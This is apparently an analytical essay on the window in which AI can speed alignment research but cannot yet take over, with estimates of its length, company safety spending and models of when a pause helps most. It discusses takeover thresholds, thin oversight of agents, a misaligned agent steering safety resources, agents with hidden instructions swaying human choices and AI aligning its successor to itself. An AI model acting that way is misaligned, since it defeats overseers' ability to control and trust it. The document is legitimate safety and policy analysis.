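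Better ways of checking AI's work would help with both problems. If they cut the share of work needing human judgement from a third to a tenth, a half-year window would be worth five years of today's research instead of 18 months. Researchers can look for such methods before the window opens by testing them on current AI systems and finished research projects.

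## How long the window lasts and whether early arrival shortens it

These examples assumed a half-year window. Estimates of its length range from a few months to six years, partly because people define its start and end differently. The length determines how much research AI can finish, and the bold claim also requires that the length not depend on when AGI arrives.

### Where the window starts and ends

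In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith counts the window as the time AI spends in a sweet spot, where it is very useful for safety but still unable to take over. The window has no sharp start or end, because AI becomes both useful and dangerous gradually. For example, a takeover that needs thousands of copies to cooperate on one difficult plan is less worrying than one that a single copy could manage in several easy ways.

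Carlsmith uses the term "spicy zone" for the range beyond the sweet spot, where people rely on AI choosing not to take over. AI can still help with safety research there, but a mistake about its motives could be fatal.

The period Ajeya Cotra considers, as Wiblin describes it, runs from the automation of AI research to the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. That period may start before the window opens, because AI might learn to build more capable AI before it is much good at alignment. The window may also close before the period ends. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks AI no more capable than people could in principle take over if it worked fast and its copies coordinated extremely well. If he is right, the window could close well before superintelligence arrives.

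The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* measures the time between two milestones from the group's forecasts, the automated coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither milestone is defined in terms of alignment or takeover. An automated coder may still be poor at choosing research questions, and whether AI that outperforms the experts could take over depends partly on people's precautions.

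Suppose that AI automates coding in January and most AI research in July, and can do most alignment research by October. It outperforms the experts the following April, becomes able to take over in June, and becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence in December. Cotra's measure would give 17 months and the AI Futures Project's would give 15, but the window would last only eight months, from October to June.

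### Estimates of its length

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI could radically improve the handling of AI risk | AI has a real option of disempowering humanity | No figure; possibly no window at all |
| Cotra, as summarised by Wiblin | AI automates AI research | Uncontrollably powerful superintelligence | Perhaps a year or less |
| Cotra, in her own words to Wiblin | AI begins to speed up technology broadly | "everything goes totally crazy" | 12 months, two years or six years |
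| AI Futures Project | AI automates coding | AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything | 18 months at full speed, as an example |
| Greenblatt | AI can do everything needed to run an AI company | No fixed end | Progress about 20 times faster for a few months or years |
| Forethought | AI research and development is fully automated | Superintelligence | No figure; probably shorter if the start comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045 |

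Cotra gave her three figures as possibilities in an interview recorded in October 2025, and didn't say how likely each one was. Knowing which is closest to the truth would settle much of the dispute. If a third of research time needs human judgement, a six-year window is worth 18 years of present-day research, and a half-year window is worth 18 months. With a six-year window, opening it after ten years instead of three gives only a third more research in total. With a half-year window, the same delay gives more than two and a half times as much.

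The AI Futures Project gives its 18-month figure "for the sake of example", assumes that nobody slows down, and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The figure is roughly compatible with Cotra's figure of a year or less, because an automated coder might need several months to become a good alignment researcher.

Greenblatt estimated how fast AI would progress, but the length of the window also depends on how much progress separates useful AI from dangerous AI. If that is as much as AI companies used to make in three years, the window would last 18 months at twice the old pace and less than two months at 20 times the old pace. But 20 was only his middle guess in February 2025. At his 25th percentile, full automation would hardly speed up progress, because thousands of automated researchers would be waiting for the same chips to finish their experiments, and the window would last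 almost three years.

Progress could also speed up during the window. If it begins at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every six months, AI gets through the same three years' worth of progress in about ten months. The first half of that progress takes a little over six months and the second half about three and a half. People would therefore have the least time to use the AI best able to help with the hardest alignment problems.

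### Whether it has already opened

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much of a company's research AI is doing, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power.

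Claude leads a piece of work, in this sense, when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. The share that Claude led was below 1 percent in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work ran without people.

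The increase in six months is striking, though a model is not the ideal judge of its own contribution. The effect of that 26 percent on the speed of research is less clear. If the work Claude leads once took 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had made research 1.7 times as fast. If both figures are about right, a good deal of the gain comes from work that people still lead with Claude's help.

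METR spent 11 weeks on its study, but its evidence is hard to examine because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. But METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

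All these figures describe AI research in general. For alignment research, the window is open only for some of the work. One could say that it opened in 2026 if correcting measurable failures counts as "much of alignment research", or that it hasn't opened at all if the outcome depends on judging whether a model is safe.

There is better evidence that the window hasn't closed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is roughly what one would expect inside the window, when AI can't take over but people have little assurance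 that it wouldn't want to.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review but asked for no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning of automated research.

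A finding about July also goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic has kept up twice its old pace, the time from mid-July to early December has brought as much progress as nine months used to. Nobody has a dependable way to tell when the window closes, and a few months may be most of it. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

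Cotra has suggested watching what people hand over to AI as well as what AI can do. In the interview with Wiblin, she wanted companies to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. Progress is limited while people have to approve the work, so a sharp rise in work that AI both does and approves would suggest that the fastest part of takeoff was near. It would also mean that people had stopped checking much of what the AI did when they most needed to know whether they could trust it.

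### Why an early window may be a short one

Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AGI arrives later, partly because it expects AI to automate the faster ways of improving AI earlier. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software for training and running AI, designing better chips, or helping factories make more chips. A company can start using a better training method within days, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects takeoff to come mostly from better software, with rapid jumps in ability. Later takeoffs are more likely to depend on chip production.

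This reasoning needs an extra step, because a later date doesn't by itself slow software progress. If AI first automated software research in 2035, and software still had a lot of room to improve, takeoff could be just as fast as in 2027. The argument works if a late arrival is evidence that software improvements alone were too weak to produce a rapid takeoff, so progress depended on getting more chips. That seems likely on average, but a long political pause could also delay AGI while leaving the software problem as easy as before.

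Forethought's other, more general reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, both the arrival of AGI and the progression from useful to dangerous AI take longer. Suppose AI needs ten equal improvements to become useful and three more to become able to take over. People need two months for each improvement in one world and a year in the other. In both, AI makes research four times as fast once it is useful. The window opens after 20 months in the first world and lasts six weeks. In the second, it opens after ten years and lasts nine months. The second window is six times as long, even if nobody in that world did any alignment research in the first ten years.

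The pattern doesn't hold if all the difficulty comes before the window. For example, AI might be stuck for a decade because it can't learn from months of experience, until one discovery solves the problem. If the next improvements were then easy, AGI would arrive late and the window would still be short. This reason should carry less weight for someone who thinks AI needs one missing idea than for someone who expects many small improvements.

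A fast takeoff would be dangerous both because it leaves little time and because it could make AI harder to oversee. Forethought thinks the best defences use weaker AI that people trust to keep stronger AI in check, by monitoring it, securing computers against it and judging its work during training. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the weaker AI has some chance of noticing what the stronger one is doing. If abilities jump, the trusted AI may be too far behind to be much use.

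### Unused computing power

Altman believed in 2023 that early arrival would slow takeoff, mainly because less unused computing power (a "compute overhang") would have built up. Suppose researchers discover how to build AGI when the leading company has a million chips. The company can run only as many copies as those chips allow until factories make more. If the discovery comes three years later, and the company's stock of chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, it has nearly 16 million chips and can run almost 16 times as many automated researchers on the first day.

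On this view, AGI is safer if it arrives while computing power is still scarce. But the example assumes that the extra chips don't improve AI during those three years. AI companies have generally used new chips to train more capable models as soon as they got them. If they continue to do this, AI will improve a little with each delivery, and no large reserve of computing power will build up for AGI to use all at once.

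Another difficulty, which a reader of Altman's statement raised at the time, was that AI companies in 2023 could have spent far more on computing than they did. If AGI had arrived then, its developers could have increased their spending many times over in the following year or two. An early AGI would therefore have had more room to grow than one that arrived after companies had spent the money.

Companies have since used much of this reserve, and what remains inside any one company looks modest. Greenblatt guessed in early 2025 that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers and the rest for experiments and training. If such a company stopped serving customers, it would have only a third more computing power for research. Even if customers took 70 percent, dropping them would multiply the computing power for research by 3.3. That would speed up takeoff, but it is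 much smaller than the 16-fold jump in the example.

New chips would also add little during a short window. A stock that grows 2.5-fold in a year grows by 58 percent in six months, so most of a rapid takeoff would have to come from using the same chips better. The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have come about this way, since, according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain it. A company can evidently speed up a good deal without a hidden store of chips, and hurrying to keep that store small would not prevent this.

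So unused computing power is a poor reason to hurry towards AGI now, though it is a better reason to be careful about how to slow down. The AI Futures Project favours slowing down but warns that a long international agreement could produce "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that nobody is using to make AI more capable. If the agreement then collapsed, takeoff could be very fast. Even chips that had been used to serve customers for ten years could be switched to AI research within a day. The group's plan for such an agreement therefore includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Limiting chip production as well as training would also keep the stock smaller.

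A bigger stock of chips could help alignment too. With 16 times as many copies, AI could do eight times as much alignment research even if the window shrank from six months to three. But people would have half as long to check the results, and governments half as long to respond. If human judgement limits the pace of alignment research, the lost months would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra copies.

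### A sign of a short window or a cause of one

Both of Forethought's reasons make early AGI a sign of a short window, but they don't imply that bringing AGI forward would shorten the window or that delaying it would lengthen it. Similarly, a driver who reaches the halfway point of an unfamiliar road early can expect to finish early, because the road is probably good. Setting out an hour later would delay the driver's arrival at the halfway point, but the second half would take just as long.

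Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the window lasts six months if it is easy and 24 months if it is hard. AGI arrives before 2030 in 80 percent of the easy worlds and 20 percent of the hard ones. Someone who learns that AGI will arrive before 2030 should then expect a window of about ten months, while someone who learns that it will arrive later should expect about 20. But if governments held AGI back until after 2030 in every world and then lifted all restrictions, the average window would still be 15 months. A late arrival would no longer be evidence that the research was hard, so it would no longer be a reason to expect a longer window.

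The claim that the date doesn't matter can therefore be good advice even if the date helps predict how long the window lasts. Someone who believes that everything depends on the window should still be alarmed by forecasts of AGI in 2027, because a short window is more likely if AGI arrives early. But governments wouldn't necessarily get the long window of a naturally late AGI by delaying an early one.

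The example assumes that the delay leaves everything else as it was, and real delays would not. How people bring about the change in the date makes a difference to the window:

- *Restrictions that stay in force.* If a limit on computing power for AI research continues into takeoff, it slows takeoff as well. But the AI Futures Project notes a trade-off in when to start. Acting earlier puts off the automated coder by more and lengthens takeoff by less.
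- *Precautions.* Extra years give people time for the precautions that extend Carlsmith's sweet spot, including slow ones such as building defences against biological weapons. Greenblatt thinks good precautions might keep AI under control even when it is somewhat more capable than people, though not when it is far more capable.
- *Competition.* Altman's other reason for preferring an early AGI was that coordination would be easier. Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead if AI research became fully automated only in 2045, whereas an American company would very likely lead in 2027. A leader with a close rival has less freedom to linger in the window.
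- *The method of hurrying.* A company might bring AGI forward by a year by handing as much of its research as possible to AI. It would then enter the window with that system already running at full speed, and hurrying really would have made the window shorter.

Delay therefore lengthens the window in some of these ways and shortens it in others, and nobody has measured the size of any of these effects. Precautions are the clearest reason to expect extra years to help, provided that people use the years to take them. There is somewhat better evidence that early arrival is a sign of a short window, because many different obstacles would both postpone AGI and slow takeoff.

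### The kind of AI that arrives early

Early arrival may also be a sign that the alignment problem is easier, even if the window is short. Forethought suggests that today's type of AI could be unusually safe because language models grasp human values. Superintelligence is especially likely to be descended from language models if it arrives soon.

How reassuring this is depends on how much of the original language model survives later training. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks, rewarding whatever succeeds, which is closer to how a game-playing AI learns. A model can understand what people want and still learn that something else earns the reward. Cotra writes that after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety.

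Deliberate delay wouldn't necessarily lose the advantage. If governments held AI back for three years, companies would probably still be building language models afterward, and people would understand those models better. A delay of 20 years would give a different design much more time to replace them. An agreement could also try to keep the safer type in use by restricting research into replacements, although someone would have to decide which designs were safer.

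Forethought judges that takeover is less likely on longer timelines, even after accounting for this advantage of early arrival. It bases this partly on slower takeoff and partly on extra preparation, people and money. A deliberate delay might not slow takeoff, but it could still provide the other benefits.

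## How much AI labour would go to alignment

Companies could spend even a long window on making AI more capable rather than on alignment. In the worked example, the amount of alignment research is proportional to the length of the window times the share of AI labour working on alignment, so two years with 2 percent of the labour produces as much research as six months with 8 percent.

The share of AI labour that goes to alignment can also change how long the window lasts. Suppose that a company splits all its AI labour between capability research and alignment, and that AI becomes dangerous after a fixed amount of capability research. With 5 percent of the labour on alignment, the window lasts six months. If the company raises this to 50 percent, capability research slows to just over half its previous speed, and the window lasts over 11 months. The company then does 19 times as much alignment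 research, because it devotes ten times the share of labour to it for nearly twice as long. But it gets the extra time only if no rival builds dangerous AI in the meantime.

### What companies have promised

In 2023 OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI had broken the promise.

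Even a company that kept such a promise would give alignment a shrinking share of its computing power, because its total keeps growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing roughly triples each year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's spending is about 2 percent of what the company spends two years later, and less than 1 percent after three. The share would have fallen more slowly if the computing power OpenAI had secured included chips it was still waiting for. To avoid the decline, a company would have to promise a share of whatever computing power it has at the time.

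When Ajeya Cotra spoke to Wiblin in October 2025, the leading companies all planned to redirect AI labour to safety once AI became dangerous, but none had said what fraction. They would also have to divide that labour between alignment and other protective work, such as defending against biological and computer attacks and helping political institutions adapt. A company could keep a promise to devote a fifth of its AI labour to "safety" and still devote much less to alignment.

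Anthropic had committed to pause under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. It dropped these commitments in February 2026, and the organisers of a public statement in November cited the decision as a reason to call the company unsafe. The commitments didn't reserve any labour for alignment, but a pause would probably have raised alignment's share of AI labour by freeing agents from capability research.

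In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He gives no threshold for stopping, and the people who would make that decision have the most to lose by stopping.

A company can also promise results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in February 2026 the company set a goal of automating the search for jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The automated method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic pays for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early. This shows that a company can set a safety target and put enough work into meeting it. But Anthropic can change its goals, and it is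 much harder to set a target for research whose success nobody knows how to measure.

### What they spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). No other leading company seems to have published a comparable figure.

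The figure is close to the 5 percent in the less favourable version of the worked example. But 5 percent is still an assumption in a model of the window, because one company's spending in one week in July doesn't show what companies will do when AI can carry out most research. Using 6 percent instead changes little. If all of the output is useful, the later world's lead in total research falls from 45 to 39 percent.

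Anthropic's figure also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. If serving customers used a quarter of the total, as Greenblatt guessed for OpenAI in 2025, 4.5 percent of all the company's computing power would go to safety.

Labour is harder to measure than computing power. One large training run can use more chips than months of alignment experiments, so safety work may well get a larger share of researchers' time than its 6 percent share of computing power. But most of that work may not be automated yet. About 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power went to AI-driven work in the same week. If AI drove the same fraction of safety work as of other research, automated safety research used about 0.7 percent of the company's research computing power.

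Evidence from outside the companies is rougher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A January 2026 analysis, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, collected the titles of companies' research publications and used an AI model to judge which were about safety. It counts a short blog post and a year-long project equally, and according to the analysis, OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's index of papers. Companies have less reason to keep safety research secret than discoveries that would help their rivals, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research.

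Anthropic chose to report how it divides its computing power partly because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But nobody outside the company has verified the 6 percent. METR had planned to check how much computing power Anthropic spent on safety, but that check was dropped from its study midway.

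An auditor would also need to know what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next one. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies avoid a limit by renaming their projects. With a looser definition of safety, a company could double its safety share without changing what anyone works on.

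### Who will decide the share

Companies are also passing more of these decisions to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the process into three parts. AI agents first take over the work itself, then the review of other agents' work, and finally the choice of research directions and the approval of major steps such as releasing a model. According to the report, companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028, after which AI would develop its successors without human direction or approval.

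In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on research and engineering. If 6 percent of them worked on safety, 1,800 agents would be working on it around the clock, several times the number of people on Olson's flight. Even a small share can therefore be a lot of labour, which supports the claim that a month inside the window is worth more than a month before it, though how much more depends on how good the agents are.

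Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. This review is also safety labour, and the pressure to cut it grows as other work speeds up. Anthropic has reported that Claude's working sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. A company that removed all the waiting could get up to five times as much work from the same number of sessions, if it had enough chips to run them.

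People still set the overall research direction and make the most important decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating more and more of AI development to AI, but that full automation is not inevitable. The 2027–2028 dates are companies' expectations, and a company raising money has reasons to sound optimistic about automation.

If the companies are right, however, AI agents may be deciding how much AI labour goes to alignment by the time the decision matters most. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a misaligned agent could approve safety experiments that waste resources. The company's accounts would still show 6 percent, or 20 percent, going to safety. Keeping a person in charge might not prevent this. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option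 86 percent of the time. A company's promise to spend a certain share on safety therefore means less if it also lets AI agents decide how to spend that share.

### What competition does to the share

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI harms safety research in two ways. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also gives companies and countries a reason to put people and AI to work on capabilities, or on fending off rivals. If a race cut the time with one generation from six months to three, and the share of AI labour spent on alignment from 6 percent to 3, AI would do a quarter as much alignment research.

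Racing may also make the remaining research less useful. Much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, and that knowledge helps little if the company feels unable to delay the model.

The claim about time holds only if nothing else changes. If AI improves twice as fast because companies have twice as many AI researchers, and alignment keeps its share of them, AI does twice as much alignment research each month, so the shorter window contains as many researcher-years of alignment work. There would still be less time for human checking and for experiments that have to run one after another, but alignment would lose labour only if competition lowered its share. The incentives make that likely, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't measure the effect, and nobody has published the share a company gives to safety over several years.

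Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own example shows how hard it is to escape a race. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Supporters of racing might put the payoff at 2 each if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 1 because of the added danger. Each country still does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than nothing. If AI companies face similar choices, convincing their leaders that a race is dangerous won't be enough to make them move labour to alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, however, that countries can influence whether their rivals race, through agreements and perhaps deterrence.

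### Whether safety work pays for itself

Competition matters less if safety work is cheap. In the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run. At that rate, a million dollars would pay for 250,000 hours of the AI's work. A company can therefore buy a great deal of alignment research for little money, at least on problems that a computer can score.

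The $4 an hour doesn't cover the training chips or the people who check what the AI finds. An hour of checking at $150 costs as much as 37 hours of the AI's work, so if people have to read the results carefully, human labour soon becomes most of the cost.

The price could also be misleading during takeoff. An agent that can do good alignment research can probably help build the next model too, and the company gives up that help when it assigns the agent to alignment. If the company believes a small lead could become permanent, it may value that help at far more than $4 an hour.

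A large increase in safety's share of computing may slow capability research only modestly. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing from 6 to 20 percent, the share left for everything else would fall from 94 to 80 percent. If progress slowed in proportion, six months of capability research would take about seven. A company with a comfortable lead could accept that delay, but one with a rival two weeks behind might not.

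Some safety work also brings in money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the "for-profit value" of safety and interpretability research as a reason to keep it inside the company. Amodei also describes a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar influence, but accepts that commercial competition also drives a very real race to the bottom.

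Amodei has an interest in this account, but it is plausible for practices that employees and customers can see. A bank will pay more for an agent that ignores instructions hidden in an email, but it has little reason to pay for research into whether a model two generations later will scheme against its developers. Companies are therefore likely to pay for work on failures that people already notice, which AI can already do fairly well, and to neglect the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

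### Whether a later date would raise the share

A later AGI date would not by itself make companies spend a larger share of their AI labour on alignment. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI reportedly broke its promise and Anthropic withdrew its commitments to pause. Two companies are a small sample, and competition intensified over the same period, but their record gives little reason to expect companies to act differently if they had another few years.

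More time before AGI could help if people used it to pass laws, or if a serious accident frightened companies without destroying them. A richer safety community could also buy AI labour, as Forethought suggests, rather than wait for companies to provide it. But if AGI came later, there might be more competitors, or companies might have grown used to spending very little on safety.

A later date is more likely to raise the total amount of labour. Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Any activity that kept a constant share of that spending would have grown about 90-fold. Such growth helps a lot if alignment takes a fixed amount of work, even at a 6 percent share. It helps much less if every advance in capability creates new alignment problems, because capability research has grown as well.

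Alignment's share of AI labour is more likely to rise if the delay comes from a limit on capability research. Such a limit would free chips for other work, including alignment, whereas a delay caused only by the difficulty of AI research would not. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a limit cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. Serving customers takes 51 percent, which leaves 29 percent for everything else, including safety. Anthropic likewise expects its own figures to change if companies coordinate a slowdown.

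Companies could also raise the share of AI labour that goes to alignment without delaying AGI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety research uses chips that would have served customers, more capable AI arrives on the same dates as before. In the model, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

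These percentages depend on how productive one assumes safety research to be, and nobody knows how productive AI will be at it near the end of the window. But Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. Companies could therefore make such a commitment now. But in Gan's model a regulator imposes the choice, while a real company that turned customers away to keep its commitment would lose revenue to its rivals.

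## When a month of delay reduces risk most

A law that slowed every company at once would remove that disadvantage. But a government might keep such a law for only a year or so, perhaps because a foreign rival was catching up, so it would have to choose which year. It could slow companies down now, wait until AI can do much of alignment research, or wait until shortly before AI can take over.

### Saving restraint for the window

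Carlsmith would save a slowdown for the sweet spot because an earlier pause mostly gives human researchers more time, while a pause during it also gives more time to a vast number of AI researchers. Waiting until after it would mean doing the research with AI that could already disempower everyone.

Carlsmith's own reply is that one slowdown may not use up people's willingness to accept another. A slowdown gives companies and governments practice at negotiating and enforcing one, and leaves them with inspectors and reusable monitoring equipment. It also makes the next slowdown seem less outlandish. Carlsmith thinks people are right to distrust a developer that races toward danger while promising to slow down at the last second. The AI Futures Project adds that if governments wait to slow down until AI has automated coding, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone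 agrees that it has.

In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns against thinking in terms of one big pause. He would rather have developers show, at each new level of ability, that the next level is safe enough to build, which would spread the delay over many stages. But if a rival is only a year behind, each month spent at one stage leaves one less for the others.

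### Two sources of danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends, 18 months later at full speed, when AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything. The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Part of it comes from using the current model, which has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

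*hazard = (hazard from using the model + hazard from advancing) × e^(−S)*

Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the hazard. Without new knowledge, slowing down would only increase the risk, because the company would take the same dangerous steps and spend longer with each model between them.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a chance of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

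For a takeoff at full speed, *H* is 1.386, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose the company instead stops improving its AI for the first 12 months but continues its usual safety research. The safety yield is 0.086 a month, so each month of research lowers all later hazard by about 8.3 percent. Twelve months of research multiply the later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, which reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Using the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, so *H* is 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent.

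None of this is evidence that a year's pause would work so well. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and all three are judgements. In that example, 40 percent was the risk under a legal cap on how much danger each company may cause. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to the same level and chose the yield to fit. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent, which the same proportional cut would reduce to 10 percent. The model is therefore a better guide to when a pause helps most than to how much risk would remain.

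### Why the last months are a bad time to stop

An extra month of research protects against all the hazard still ahead, but it also means another month of using the current AI:

*net saving = yield × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still*

In Gan's scenario, AI improves slowly for a year and then very fast. It goes through the upper half of its ability range in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the hazard. The table shows how much an extra month reduces risk at different points. Gan calculates the first row, and the others follow from the same equations.

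| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of research | Added by standing still for a month | Net saving | Risk if a 12-month pause starts then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 9 | 1.304 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.103 | 46% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

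Starting a pause nine months late raises the risk by only six percentage points, because by then little of the danger has passed and the AI in use is still fairly weak. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. A company that paused in month 17 would spend a year running a system that was already very dangerous, and the risk would rise from 75 to 90 percent.

A real company could switch that system off and go back to an older one, which Gan's model does not allow. The AI Futures Project recommends this if a company catches its AI trying to align the next model to itself. That option would make a late pause much less dangerous than the last row suggests, though a company that used it would lose its best AI's help with research.

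Gan also finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing and the company's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. This is because the company afterwards has more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level. The usual worry is that computing power left unused during a pause will raise the risk later. Gan's result relies heavily on the assumption that the danger of advancing depends on how far AI improves and not on how fast. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the extra chips could raise the risk instead.

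### When it pays to wait for better AI

In the table, safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff and its results never go out of date. Both assumptions favour an early pause. Better AI might do better research, and a lie detector built for one model might work poorly on a very different successor. Gan therefore tests cases in which research productivity triples over the course of takeoff, half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end, or both.

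In these comparisons, the company gives safety research the computing power that capability research was using, so safety research proceeds 2.16 times as fast as usual. The pause again lasts 12 months, and the risk without the pause is 75 percent.

| Yield at the end of takeoff | Knowledge retained across takeoff | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
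|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A tripled yield makes no difference by itself because the yield rises with ability, and ability has barely risen by the middle of takeoff. At month 9, research is only about a fifth more productive than at the start. An immediate pause removes 89 percent of all later hazard, and a pause at month 9 would remove about 93 percent of the hazard left at that point. That small improvement does not make up for nine months with less protection.

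If half the knowledge becomes useless along the way, an immediate pause protects the final models much less, and waiting helps more. By month 9.2, AI has covered only 18 percent of its range of ability, but research is about 22 percent more productive, and 57 percent of what people learn survives to the end instead of 50 percent. A pause at that point therefore gives the final models about 39 percent more protection, measured by *S*, than an immediate one.

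Even so, choosing the best month lowers the risk by only three points compared with starting at once. The best month also comes well before the steep part of takeoff. Gan's results therefore give some support to waiting for better AI, but very little to waiting until AI is nearly able to take over.

How companies use the pause matters far more. Each case below assumes a 12-month delay at month 0, with the original yield and no loss of knowledge. The first follows from Gan's equations, and Gan reports the other three.

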